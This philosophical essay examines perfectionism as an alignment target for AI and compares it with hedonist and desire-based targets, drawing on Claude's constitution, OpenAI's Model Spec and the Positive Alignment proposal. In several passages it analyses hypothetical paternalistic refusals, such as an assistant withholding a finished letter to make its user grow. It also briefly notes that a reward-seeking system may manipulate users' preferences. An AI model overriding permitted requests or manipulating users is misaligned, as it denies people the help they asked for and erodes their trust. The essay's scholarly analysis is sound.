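# Perfectionism as a target for AI alignment: what it would have an AI promote, and how it fails

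## What perfectionism is and what it means to make it an AI's target

Perfectionism, in moral and political philosophy, is the view that some activities, states and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys them, and that a good life develops or achieves them. The term does not refer here to getting every detail right. *Perfectionism* (Hurka, 2021) lists knowledge, moral virtue, aesthetic appreciation and the achievement of difficult goals among the goods that perfectionists have historically named. A high degree of any such good is an excellence. Perfectionism bears on AI because developers have to give a system an alignment target, meaning whatever they train or instruct it to bring about or respect. Candidates include excellence, what people prefer and what they enjoy.

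The candidate targets lead to different responses even to ordinary requests. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to write the speech she will give at her brother's wedding on Saturday. An assistant that serves her preferences writes it in the tone and length she asked for. An assistant that aims at pleasure may add jokes for the guests, and it writes the speech for her unless she would enjoy writing it herself. An assistant that serves excellence, the perfectionist target, has more to weigh. Finding her own words might deepen her bond with her brother and exercise an ability she rarely uses, so the assistant might ask what she remembers of him and help her with her own draft. But she may be a doctor on a week of night shifts, or halfway through writing a novel, and then it is perhaps better to give her a finished speech and let her get back to work. If she says "I just want the speech",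 this assistant treats her words as evidence about what is good for her, whereas an assistant that serves her preferences does as she asks.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar case in *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of values and rules that Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. They note that someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and they accept reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. That test still depends on what the person would want. A perfectionist would also ask how the reliance affects the person's abilities, and might object even if the person would endorse never learning anything again.

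### Against hedonism and desire theories

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) defines perfectionism by two denials. Perfectionists deny that things are good because people desire them, or would desire them under suitable conditions. They also deny that something must be a pleasant state of mind, or cause one, to be good. They can still count some experiences as goods.

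Perfectionism rejects hedonism, the theory that a person's well-being consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* collects the standard test cases. In one, a soul in heaven must choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster, which feels a faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. If only the amount of pleasure counts, a long enough oyster life must be better, yet many people say they would refuse it at any length. In another, Robert Nozick's experience machine gives a person every sensation of writing a great novel, though they have written nothing. For a perfectionist, the achievement is missing, however good the sensation. Hedonists reply that people who value activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them, so hedonism itself can explain why the machine repels us. This reply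 is serious, and *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism after a quick look at the machine. An AI could face a similar choice in practice. If it could give the woman the glow of having spoken well more easily than it could help her speak well, a hedonist target would give it no reason, for her sake, to help her speak well instead.

Desire theorists escape the machine, since a person who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating one. On their view her well-being consists in the satisfaction of her desires. Economists took to the idea because choices are observable and pleasures are hard to measure. Its difficulties appear one repair at a time:

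- If present desires are what count, a furious boy who puts a gun to his head to spite his mother does best by pulling the trigger. So the theorist counts desires over a whole life.
- Derek Parfit then imagines a free drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict can always satisfy. More satisfied desires would make for a better life. So the theorist gives priority to desires about the shape of one's life.
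- An orphan raised in a monastery prefers to remain a monk, having no conception of the other lives on offer. So the theorist counts only the desires of someone who knows the facts.
- John Rawls imagines a brilliant mathematician who knows all the facts and wants, above everything, to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

No further repair resolves this case. Some people accept that counting grass is the best life for her. A perfectionist holds that she is wasting her gifts, and neither side has much left to say that would persuade the other. The entry takes an older diagnosis of the problem from Aristotle, which is that we desire to write a great novel because we think it is worth doing, and our desire does not make it worth doing.

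Hedonists and perfectionists can agree on which things are good and still disagree about what *makes* them good. A hedonist may recommend friendship and knowledge as strongly as a perfectionist does, because they please people. The two would disagree about the value of a friendship or a piece of knowledge that pleases nobody.

### A life that goes well and an excellent life

So far "a good life" has covered two ideas, well-being and excellence. Well-being is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. An excellent life may include sacrifices of that person's own well-being for other people or other goods, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats excellence as the broader notion and bases its general account of perfectionism on it. For example, a researcher might be able to finish a vaccine trial only by sacrificing her health and most of her friendships. If she finishes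 it, her life may be admirable but go worse for her than if she had left. Some perfectionists would count the achievement towards her well-being, which makes the sacrifice smaller but doesn't necessarily remove it. An AI that aims at her well-being might advise her to leave the trial, while one that aims at excellent lives might encourage her to stay, even if she would be worse off. Anyone who defines an AI's target as "the good life" should know which advice it would lead the AI to give.

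### Three versions, and some names

Perfectionists also differ over whether the goods derive from human nature. Human-nature perfectionists hold that the good is developing and exercising the capacities central to being human. Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity* sets out the traditional argument that what is good for a living thing depends on its nature, that its nature involves certain capacities, and that a life lived according to those capacities is therefore good for it. On this view, understanding a proof is good because it exercises human reason. Objective-goods perfectionists name the goods directly. They list friendship, for example, without having to derive it from a theory of human nature. Hurka calls the first view the narrower sense of "perfectionism" and the second the broader sense. The first group has to explain which capacities are central, and the second why its list includes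 these items and no others.

Nonhumanistic perfectionists hold that great works or discoveries have value apart from any effect on human lives. On this view, a cantata would keep its value even if nobody were left to hear it. If what matters about the wedding speech is its quality, and the AI writes better than the woman does, then the AI should write it, even if she would grow as a speaker by writing it herself.

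None of these versions requires that there be one perfect life, although the name suggests it. People differ in talent and temperament, so one person may develop her nature as fully through music as another does through mathematics or athletics. But a perfectionist must hold that some ways of living are not valuable, even for people who embrace them fully.

The perfectionist tradition is correspondingly mixed. Aristotle argued that the characteristic human activity is exercising reason, and that the human good lies in doing so well, in accordance with the virtues. John Stuart Mill called himself a hedonist, yet he ranked some pleasures above others by their quality and considered individuality, leading one's life on one's own terms, essential to a good life. T. H. Green held that the good of others contributes substantially to one's own, and that inequality holds back the rich as well as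 the poor. Philosophers associate Friedrich Nietzsche with the opposite extreme, on which only the excellence of a few great figures, such as Socrates or Goethe, matters. In 1993, Thomas Hurka gave human-nature perfectionism a modern form in which everyone should pursue the greatest development of all human beings at all times. Joseph Raz, in 1986, made autonomy central, defined it as directing one's own life among worthwhile options, and concluded that governments may favour those options.

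### Value, morality and politics

Perfectionism can be a theory of value about what is excellent, a moral theory about what anyone ought to promote, or a political view about what an authority may promote. Raz's conclusion is political, unlike Aristotle's argument about reason. An AI target needs an answer at all three levels, because the answers do not follow from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being notes that a person can hold a highly elitist conception of well-being and also a strict liberal view that forbids paternalism, which means overriding or steering people's choices for their own good.

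At the moral level, some perfectionists tell each person to pursue her own perfection and derive her duties to others from that. Designers could hardly give an AI this form of perfectionism unchanged, because the AI would then aim to perfect itself. Other perfectionists give everyone an equally basic reason to promote other people's perfection. Immanuel Kant denied that there could be such a duty. One argument for his view is that many excellences require self-direction, so nobody can achieve them for someone else. This applies to machines too, since an AI cannot do the woman's practising for her. Perfectionists usually reply to Kant that people can still improve the conditions under which others pursue excellence, and this is the most an AI could do for her.

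A designer must also decide whether the AI should maximise excellence, secure enough of it, or pursue it only within limits set by other moral principles. The training method may influence this choice. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can, and Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that such systems will probably be easier to align with moral theories that also maximise something. A designer who decides only which goods the AI should promote may therefore end up with a maximising morality that nobody chose.

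The political level concerns whether a state may favour better ways of living over worse ones even when people disagree about which are better. Political perfectionists say it may, and defenders of neutrality say it may not. A company whose assistant advises millions of people is not a state, but it must also decide whether to steer them towards better ways of living. In the wedding example, a designer could accept that the woman would do better to write her own speech and that the assistant should generally help people develop, but still have the assistant write the speech because the designer thinks it has no standing to steer an adult who asked for one.

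### Why look past preferences

Giving people what they want would be a simpler target, and much AI training comes close to it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann 2026) argues that alignment can be tested only against a specified target, and "human values" is too vague to be one. Gabriel distinguishes six candidates: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or well-being, and values. In practice, developers mostly use preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare a model's outputs. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, then train the original model to score well on it.

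Preferences make a poor final standard. They can be short-sighted, as in addiction. They can also be adaptive. Gabriel cites Amartya Sen's observation that people who have known little but misfortune may reconcile themselves to deprivation and stop wanting more. And an AI can manipulate them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes how a system that collects reward across many tasks gains by persuading its user to give it instructions that are easier to satisfy. Freezing the preferences does not help much, because the model then optimises against a snapshot while its users keep changing, as *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes. If developers keep updating the snapshot instead, the system's own conduct helps to shape its standard, an effect that Großmann calls performative target shift.

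Serving the preferences people would have if they were better informed would correct for errors of fact. It would do less for someone whose wants have adapted to an oppressive or addictive environment. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, her new preferences are in no sense more informed or more rational than her old ones, so more information will not settle which the AI should serve.

Imagine a man whose assistant has gradually taken over his reading, his plans and his messages to friends. He is content, wants nothing else, and would want nothing else if he knew all the facts. A desire theorist would find nothing missing from his life, and a hedonist could object only if some other life would please him more. A perfectionist can point to what he no longer understands, the things he has stopped making and the friendships he no longer keeps up himself. A satisfied but stunted life like his is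 the case that most favours a perfectionist target, because hedonists and desire theorists could identify the problem just as well if he were miserable.

If a contented man's life can be lacking by perfectionist standards, so can anybody's. Critics call such theories élitist because they imply that things people neither want nor enjoy are good for them. One reply is that a theory can be both élitist and true. Another is that the levels are separate, so a judgement about the man's life does not by itself entitle an AI to rearrange it.

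The weakness of preferences as a target does not establish perfectionism either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude from the same evidence that an assistant should be aligned with the norms of its role, so that it respects a person's values, helps her to choose with good information and takes no position on which option is best when the choice is hard. Gabriel sees much to recommend in objective interests and finds the disagreement about well-being relatively narrow, but he has in mind goods like health, shelter, education and social relationships. A perfectionist target includes more than these, and agreement about these goods does not show agreement about the rest. Gabriel also argues that interests are an incomplete guide to conduct, since stealing may be in a person's interest and still be wrong.

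Excellence may be a less stable standard than it looks. Gabriel points out that an AI can only align with beliefs about value. An assistant that shifts what people want can presumably also shift what they admire, so if developers keep asking people what excellence is, the target will drift. They could fix the answer in advance, but any error in it would then be built into the target.

Someone who has to write such a target, or to judge one, therefore faces a series of questions:

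1. Does a proposal to make AI serve "flourishing" mean excellence by that word, or only satisfaction and health?
2. Which capacities or goods count as excellence?
3. How should an AI compare excellences, such as friendship and scientific understanding, that may share no common scale?
4. How does excellence add up across people, and do the greatest achievements count for extra?
5. Whose excellence counts: that of people, of works such as the speech itself, or of the AI?
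6. May an AI favour one view of the good life among people who reasonably disagree?
7. By which means may it improve anyone?
8. What evidence would show that people's capacities had grown, and that the AI had not merely done the work for them?

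## Proposals to aim AI at human flourishing, and how to tell which are perfectionist

"Flourishing" is a common translation of *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for living well, and some AI developers now use it for what their systems should support. Three questions help to tell whether a proposal that uses the word is perfectionist:

1. Do the authors count something as good for people, whether or not those people want or enjoy it?
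2. Do they want the AI to promote it?
3. Do they let the AI put it ahead of what a person asks for?

Suppose a retired man has his AI assistant write a letter to his granddaughter every Sunday. He likes the letters, she likes getting them, and he has no wish to write them himself. Someone who thinks his life would still be better if he wrote them holds a perfectionist theory of value, but may want the AI to leave him alone. Someone who thinks the AI should try to get him to write them has made excellence part of its alignment target. Allowing the AI to withhold the letter for that purpose would be paternalism.

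Whether overriding a request is perfectionist depends partly on the reason for it. If the man said in January that he wanted to become a better writer, and asked the assistant to refuse him finished letters, then an assistant that refuses in March is following one of his wishes against another, which a desire theorist can approve of. The refusal is perfectionist only if it doesn't rest on any wish of his. It also depends on which good the proposal names. A broken leg is bad for a man even if he doesn't mind it, so a proposal that names only health counts something as good regardless of people's attitudes, but it sets no aim for their abilities or achievements.

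Even a firm rule against overriding people leaves a designer plenty of influence, because people don't specify every detail of what they want. The man who asks for "a letter" has not said whether he wants the assistant to ask what he did that week. An assistant that asks every Sunday might lead him to write half the letter himself by spring, without ever refusing a request.

### Positive Alignment

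In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose flourishing as a technical target for AI research. They work at the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, among other places, but write in a personal capacity. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, much as twentieth-century psychology concentrated on illness. They want to add to this work, which they call negative alignment, not replace it. A positively aligned system would remain safe and cooperative while actively supporting human and ecological flourishing. It would allow for many conceptions of the good life, fit the context, be subject to many centres of oversight, and be "user-authored", meaning that users and communities decide which goals it pursues.

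They explain the difference using the idea of an attractor from dynamical systems theory, a state that a system tends to settle into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. They picture all the ways an AI might behave as a landscape. Some hollows in it are failures, such as manipulation, invented facts, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Rules and safety training put up ridges that keep the AI's behaviour out of these hollows. The rest of the landscape is a wide plain of behaviour that is merely not unsafe, and negative alignment favours no part of it over any other. Positive alignment would add hollows for stable patterns of behaviour that help people flourish in a particular context. One of these hollows stands for flourishing that people direct themselves.

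The marble stands for the AI's behaviour, not the user's life. The picture does not by itself commit anyone to perfectionism, because it would look much the same if the AI settled into doing whatever people choose. Laukkonen and colleagues hope that a good attractor would keep a model away from failures that developers otherwise have to patch one at a time, including failures that no one had written a rule for. They support this hypothesis by analogy with psychology, citing findings that methods for building well-being can also reduce psychiatric symptoms.

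Laukkonen and colleagues take a broad list of goods from research on flourishing: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, meaning and purpose, character and virtue, and close relationships. They sort theories of well-being into four families, based on pleasure, desire, lists of objective goods, and the excellent exercise of human capacities. They call only the last family perfectionist, but objective-list theories are also perfectionist in the broader sense. They decline to choose among the four because they expect the goods to reinforce one another. For example, virtues help a person reach meaningful goals, which satisfies her and makes her happy.

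That may often be true, but the four families would lead to the same conclusion about her. They differ on the man with the letters, who is content but may be neglecting an ability and a relationship. Instructions to balance all four would not settle what an AI should do in his case.

Laukkonen and colleagues do not want AI to impose an idealised conception of the good life, and their "user-authored" condition seems to prevent this. They compare an AI to a doctor or lawyer, whose client benefits from superior knowledge but keeps the final choice. In what they call consented guidance, users authorise a system to align their immediate actions with their own higher-order goals. The opposite is technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. Users may choose either an assistant that simply follows instructions or one that fosters their long-term development.

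Whether this removes the perfectionism depends on what users get to decide. If they decide what is good for them, the AI serves their considered desires and the proposal isn't perfectionist. If they decide only whether an AI may help them towards things that are good regardless of their choice, the proposal keeps its perfectionist theory of value, and consent limits only the means. Some philosophers hold an intermediate view called the endorsement constraint, which says that an activity improves a person's life only if that person affirms its value. On that view, the man would gain from writing his own letters only if he came to see value in doing so.

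Laukkonen and colleagues often write as if users decided what is good. For example, they want communities to define their own targets, and they judge consented guidance by the user's own goals. But they also let organisations anchor an AI to certain recurring values: bodily and psychological safety, and the abilities to form relationships, exercise agency, make sense of one's life and take part in a moral community. They concede that not everybody accepts these values, and that some traditions rank them below collective stability or ideological purity. An organisation that anchors its AI to them is therefore treating them as good even for people who disagree. A defender could reply that they are only conditions for pursuing any conception of the good life, but this is more plausible for safety than for making sense of one's life. The consent condition therefore limits how an AI may promote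 these values, but leaves some of the perfectionism in place.

It also does nothing for a user who has not authored anything. Someone who opens an assistant for the first time gets the default, and whoever set the default has already decided whether the assistant will ask about his week. The author is also not always the user. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that any central definition of the good life leads to paternalism or authoritarianism, and they want a market where independent groups sell sets of values to run on top of a general model. One of their examples is a parent who buys a homeschooling package from an educational charity. The parent is the author, but the AI develops the child's capacities. Laukkonen and colleagues rely on people's freedom to leave a group whose values they reject, which a child doesn't have.

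They leave open when an AI may constrain, redirect or resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of "implied or longer-term flourishing", and what should happen if its assessment of that flourishing contradicts what the person wants. They also ask who has the standing to define flourishing, by what procedure, and who is accountable if such a system fails. They partly answer the first question when they discuss training, where they suggest that models could learn to resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' *stated* long-term goals. That covers the man if he asked for practice in January. If he never did, the AI would have to act on goals that it merely attributes to him, and its own view of a good life could easily replace his.

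### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

A constitution that a company trains its models on shapes AI more directly than a research proposal does. The passages discussed here come from the version of Claude's constitution that Askell and colleagues published in January 2026. They expected to revise it in important ways, but in late November 2026 the text on Anthropic's website still opened with almost the same preface.

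Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks it to attend to what a person immediately wants from a task, the goals behind the request, unspoken standards, autonomy and well-being. Under well-being, it asks Claude to give weight to "the long-term flourishing of the user and not just their immediate interests", without being paternalistic. The passage does not define flourishing. To keep Claude from imposing its own notion of what is good for different people, the constitution points it to humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. By that standard, flattery, manipulation, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, while honesty, encouraging genuine connection and supporting a person's growth show real care.

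This looks like a short perfectionist list. It is based on what people have generally learned, so connection and growth could be good for the man with the letters even if he sought neither. The test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, which fits a desire theory instead. Askell and colleagues add that the situation is different if the person has expressed a wish to improve, or if Claude "can reasonably infer" that the dependence isn't in the person's interest. They do not say what Claude should infer this from. If Claude infers it from the person's reflective wishes, the addition changes little. If Claude infers it from accumulated wisdom, it may judge a dependence bad for someone who would endorse it, and that judgement would be perfectionist.

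Askell and colleagues want Claude to promote these goods gently. When someone relies on it for emotional support, Claude can provide that support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. They also want Claude to foster independent thinking over reliance on it, partly out of respect for the individual and partly to keep public reasoning healthy. Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make a whole society think more alike. One can accept that reason without believing that independent thought makes the thinker's own life better.

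The worry about uniformity is also an argument for pluralism. Askell and colleagues ask Claude to offer balanced perspectives where relevant and, by default, to keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself. They use "good values" to mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than a fixed set of correct values. This limits what Claude urges on people without making it neutral about whether isolation is bad for them.

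Askell and colleagues mostly reject overriding people for their own good. They want Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. If someone plans a legal but very dangerous activity, Claude can express concern but should respect that the decision is theirs. They count unrequested moralising and condescension about people's ability to make informed decisions as failures. They also forbid overriding people covertly. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make that clear, so it could not give the man a deliberately weak letter and let him think it was the best Claude could do.

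The remaining case is the open invitation, "Would you like to write the first paragraph?" Askell and colleagues suggest judging such cases by imagining a thousand different people sending the same message and choosing the response as a policy for all of them. Of a thousand people who ask for a letter to a grandchild, some would be glad to be asked about their week, but probably far fewer would welcome a weekly suggestion that they write the letter themselves.

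### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI is more reluctant to let its models promote anything on their own initiative. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, discusses the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. It explains that the Spec's opening statement of aims describes OpenAI's own goal of benefiting humanity and is not an instruction to the model. OpenAI does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. They should instead follow a chain of command, which includes the Spec and the applicable instructions of OpenAI, developers and users.

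OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the rewrite warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what a future society should choose, undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may help the user reflect, and may point out that they could regret sending an angry email or that a choice which seems harder now would better serve their deeper commitments. But it must not treat its prediction of what someone would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

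Besides perfectionism, this rule excludes acting on a user's idealised preferences against what the user actually said, even if the model has no view of its own about the good life. Askell and colleagues use predicted endorsement mainly to decide which kinds of reliance to accept, so the two companies' texts conflict less in practice than they might seem to. Both would let an assistant write the man's letter and mention, perhaps once, that his granddaughter might like to hear from him in his own words.

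Even if only the company aims to benefit humanity, that goal can still shape its models. If OpenAI chose a default behavior because it develops people's abilities, its models would promote excellence without aiming at it. The value of human agency comes close to this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This goes beyond respecting people's choices, which a model can do by not interfering, because it develops a capacity. Raz, who made autonomy central to the good life, would presumably consider that capacity worth promoting.

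OpenAI could answer that agency matters only because it helps people reach whatever goals they have. One test is whether the assistant drops the subject when the man with the letters says he is happy to hand the job over. If it keeps coaxing him, it is treating agency as good in itself rather than as a means to his ends. Newsroom America describes the new guidance on supporting agency as a set of defaults, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the Spec's user-level principles. The man can therefore probably switch the coaxing off, which favours the reading that agency is only a means.

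Keeping the larger goal with the company has an advantage: critics can read a published rule and OpenAI can revise it, whereas a model's judgement about one man's life, made in a private conversation, is much harder to check. But rules don't cover every situation. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks its models to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't explicitly address a situation. If the man's intentions don't address it either, the model needs some idea of what would be good for him, so it has to answer the question that OpenAI kept for itself.

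A warmer tone would not settle that question. Laukkonen and colleagues welcomed a December 2025 update that told OpenAI's models to love humanity and be curious, because it treated good dispositions as part of alignment. OpenAI removed those directives in October, and Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is more than a matter of style. He may be right, but an instruction to love people doesn't identify what is good for them, so a hedonist and a perfectionist who both followed it would still treat the man differently.

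The table compares the intentions stated in these texts, which models may not fully meet. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), reported that by OpenAI's own account its current models do not yet fully reflect the October Spec, and that the company is exploring new training methods. Askell and colleagues also warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

| Proposal | Good named | What the AI may do about it | Who decides |
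|---|---|---|---|
| *Positive Alignment*, by Laukkonen and colleagues | Health, satisfaction, purpose, virtue and close relationships, with no ranking | Guide people who consent, and resist short-term wishes that conflict with their stated long-term goals; whether it may go further is open | Users and communities, within safety limits and any values to which an organisation anchors the system |
| Claude's constitution of January 2026, by Askell and colleagues | Long-term flourishing, including genuine connection, personal growth and independent thinking | Encourage people and voice concern, without manipulating or moralising | The user, on matters within their own life; Anthropic, on the values it trains into Claude |
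| Model Spec of October 2026, by OpenAI | People's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves | Point out consequences and help people reflect, without acting on a guess about what they would decide | The user, within limits that OpenAI and developers set; OpenAI keeps the goal of benefiting humanity for itself |

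## Choosing which capacities or goods count as excellence

Proposals to aim AI at flourishing list goods such as close relationships, personal growth and independent thinking, but give little explanation of why they include these goods and not others. An AI will meet activities that nobody thought to list, so even a designer who treats the list as a set of firm convictions must give the AI a rule for extending it, or a substitute for one. Human-nature perfectionists think they have such a rule, because they derive their list from what human beings are.

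### From human nature to a list

Philosophers call Aristotle's derivation the function argument. He starts from common ground: everybody agrees that the best good is happiness, or living well, but they need a clearer account of what it consists in. He then reasons roughly as follows:

1. If something has a characteristic activity, or function, its good lies in performing that activity well. The good of a flautist, as a flautist, lies in playing well.
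2. Human beings have a function simply as human beings, whatever their trade.
3. Growth can't be that function, since plants grow too, and neither can perception, which other animals share. What remains is activity that involves reason.
4. The human good is therefore to engage in such activity well, in accordance with the virtues.

Aristotle derives a list of excellences from this by distinguishing reasoning from the feelings and appetites that can follow reason. People who reason well have theoretical and practical wisdom. People whose feelings and appetites follow reason have virtues of character such as courage, moderation and generosity.

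The elimination in step 3 is the weak point, because it removes any capacity that another creature shares. Fletcher points out in *Perfectionist Theories of Well-Being* that there may be no capacity that only humans have, in which case there would be no human nature to develop. Gilabert takes up Robert Nozick's thought that if we discovered beings on a distant planet who reason as well as we do, we would not conclude that reasoning had stopped being good for us. Similarly, if uniqueness were what mattered, each human excellence would stop counting as one once AI systems acquired it. A uniqueness test would also admit capacities that nobody should develop, such as the capacity to deliberately torment each other psychologically, which humans may be the only animals to have.

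In his 1993 book, Hurka no longer requires the properties that make up human nature to be unique to humans. He requires instead that nothing could be human without them and that humans have them only because they are alive. Being identical with oneself meets the first requirement but not the second, because a stone is also identical with itself. Hurka argues that a certain kind of working body meets both, as does rationality in forming beliefs and in acting.

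*Perfection and Success* (von Kriegstein, 2024) describes the general recipe for perfectionism, taken from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. A perfectionist starts with the principle that developing and exercising the central human capacities is good for us, then says which capacities are central, and finally explains what developing and exercising each of them amounts to. For Hurka, developing the body yields physical perfection, as in athletics. Exercising theoretical rationality to a high degree means knowing a lot, in the sense of having many true and justified beliefs that connect in complex ways. Exercising practical rationality yields achievement, which is greater when someone carries out a more complex and difficult plan. Gwen Bradford derives achievement from the will, the capacity to see a choice through by effort. She counts the will among the *characteristic* human capacities, so on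 her account hard work itself adds value.

These lists can lead an AI to give different advice. Aristotle's includes justice, whereas Hurka's book rejects the traditional view that perfecting oneself necessarily involves treating others morally. An AI that had only Hurka's list could count a brilliant swindle as an achievement for the swindler, and any objection would have to rest on the harm to the victims. Objective-goods perfectionists list goods without a general method for deriving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John Rawls, who characterised perfectionism by excellence in art, science and culture. A designer can correct a list like that one item at a time, but it includes no rule for deciding what else belongs on it.

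### Fires, farming and a top hat

Human nature includes much that no one would call an excellence. Bernard Williams observed that humans have sex without regard to season and start fires. Philip Kitcher's example, which von Kriegstein repeats, is producing elaborate sweat stains. Gilabert mentions the ability to block the sun from other people's view, which seems as essential to having a human body as anything.

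Dorsey turns such cases into a dilemma in *Prudential Perfectionism: A Refinement* (listed under 2025 in the directory PhilPeople), where "prudential" means concerning a person's own good. He adds the example of farming, a distinctively human capacity. Growing things may well benefit people who care about it, but it is hard to see how it could benefit someone who doesn't care about crops at all. Perfectionists can respond, as Hurka does, by narrowing their account of human nature until it excludes farming and fire-starting.

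Dorsey's next example is Bertie Wooster, P. G. Wodehouse's idle young gentleman, who escapes his aunt's angry telegrams by going to his club and spending a restful afternoon throwing cards into a top hat. The afternoon surely did him some good, yet it exercised hardly any capacity that perfectionists want on their list. If they widen the list to include it, they will probably let the fires and the farming back in too. Dorsey argues that perfectionists have to expand and contract human nature at the same time, but doesn't claim to have proved that no account could be just right.

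Antti Kauppinen has offered two repairs. In the first, a good life gives each kind of excellence a "star turn" at some point and a supporting role at others, so social life can take over from intellectual work for a while. That might help if Bertie's companions at the club matter most, but Dorsey replies that Bertie would have benefited somewhat even if he had thrown the cards alone. In the second, different perfections suit different ages, with hard work in the prime of life and relaxation in old age, which doesn't help with Bertie because he is in his prime.

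Bradford argues that seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is fundamental to our nature, so Bertie exercises a human capacity when he attains pleasure. Dorsey thinks this argument would count too much as part of our nature. If the characteristic human way of relating to pleasure counts, then so should the characteristic human way of relating to sex, which is to want it regardless of season. Someone who wanted sex only in winter would then be failing to realise her nature. She may be missing something, but surely not because her desire is seasonal. Bradford could answer that wanting sex regardless of season is a feature of how we use a capacity, and that only the capacity counts. But then she needs a principled way to tell capacities from their features, and it is hard to think of one that doesn't rely on a prior sense of which of them are worth having.

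The best reply may be to give up the claim that perfectionism explains everything that is good for people. Hurka later treated knowledge and achievement as perfectionist goods and pleasure as a good of another kind. An AI that promoted both kinds could help Bertie enjoy his afternoon without pretending that the afternoon exercised his reason, whereas one that promoted only perfectionist goods would always have a reason to suggest something better. However, counting pleasure as a separate good does not solve the problem of the sweat stains.

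### Whether the theory or the list came first

Recent defenders of human-nature perfectionism often recommend it because it explains what the familiar goods have in common. Von Kriegstein argues that they cannot claim this as support. For the explanation to count as independent support, they would have to work out which capacities are central, and what exercising them means, without considering which results they want. George Sher, a defender, concedes that his argument would be circular if he called an activity valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and called the capacity fundamental because exercising it is valuable. But whenever the theory counts something unwelcome as good, its defenders adjust their account of human nature, which guarantees a plausible list of goods.

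Von Kriegstein draws his evidence from knowledge and achievement, the two goods that perfectionists seemed to explain best. Both require success, which depends partly on luck. Someone with misleading evidence may reason as well as anyone could and still believe something false. For achievement, von Kriegstein imagines two equally outstanding women who submit equally strong applications to the same university in successive years. The university admits the first woman but rejects the second, because that year it gave an unusually large number of places to recruits for the rowing crew. Only the first woman has achieved something, but it is difficult to believe that she exercised any central capacity more than the second did.

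Sher and Bradford reply that these capacities have built-in goals, so reasoning is fully exercised only when it reaches the truth. Von Kriegstein grants that Sher makes a good case for truth as the goal of theoretical reasoning. But a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. And even if a capacity has a goal, someone who reaches it hasn't necessarily exercised the capacity better than someone who pursued it just as competently but had bad luck. Von Kriegstein thinks perfectionists should accept this and say that competent failure shares whatever they value in success, though he considers this a disadvantage for their view.

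The dispute matters for an AI that helps people with research. Suppose a student reasons carefully from a dataset she doesn't know is falsified. If the AI's list of excellences includes knowledge, her false conclusion is a loss to her, and the AI has a reason to tell her. If the list includes only the exercise of reason, her false belief does not in itself make her worse off.

Kitcher raises a related worry from biology. According to Gilabert, he describes an established view among leading biologists and philosophers of biology that would rule out any attempt to ground value in human nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* likewise finds that evolutionary biology raises serious problems for the traditional idea of human nature. Biologists treat a species as a varied, changing population, so they don't regard individuals who differ from the type as defective. If science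 doesn't identify a human essence that shows which capacities are valuable, perfectionists must be relying on values they already held.

Gilabert accepts that but denies that it makes the theory circular. On his view, our judgements about good lives are evidence for which capacities matter, while the capacities explain why those lives are good. Similarly, a doctor infers an infection from a fever and then explains the fever by the infection. I find no flaw in the distinction, but it defends less than traditional perfectionists wanted. Gilabert himself drops human nature from the theory altogether. He argues that what matters is that a capacity is valuable and that a person has it, and that we might even have reason to give ourselves a cat's night vision if we could. This leaves a list of valuable capacities and, again, the question of what unites them. Following Bradford, he answers that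 every theory of well-being eventually reaches a claim it can't explain, and that a hedonist can't explain why pleasure is good either.

### Extending the list to new cases

Suppose a teenager spends her evenings directing a dozen AI agents that build a model city, and she asks her assistant whether this is a good use of her time. On Hurka's account it may well be, since she is carrying out a complex plan. On Bradford's it counts for less, because the agents put in most of the effort. If excellence is limited to art, science and culture, the answer depends on whether the city is art. Philosophers chose these criteria with older activities in mind. If von Kriegstein is right, they also adjusted the criteria until they gave the expected answers about those activities, so the fit with familiar cases is weak evidence that they will give the right answer about the model city.

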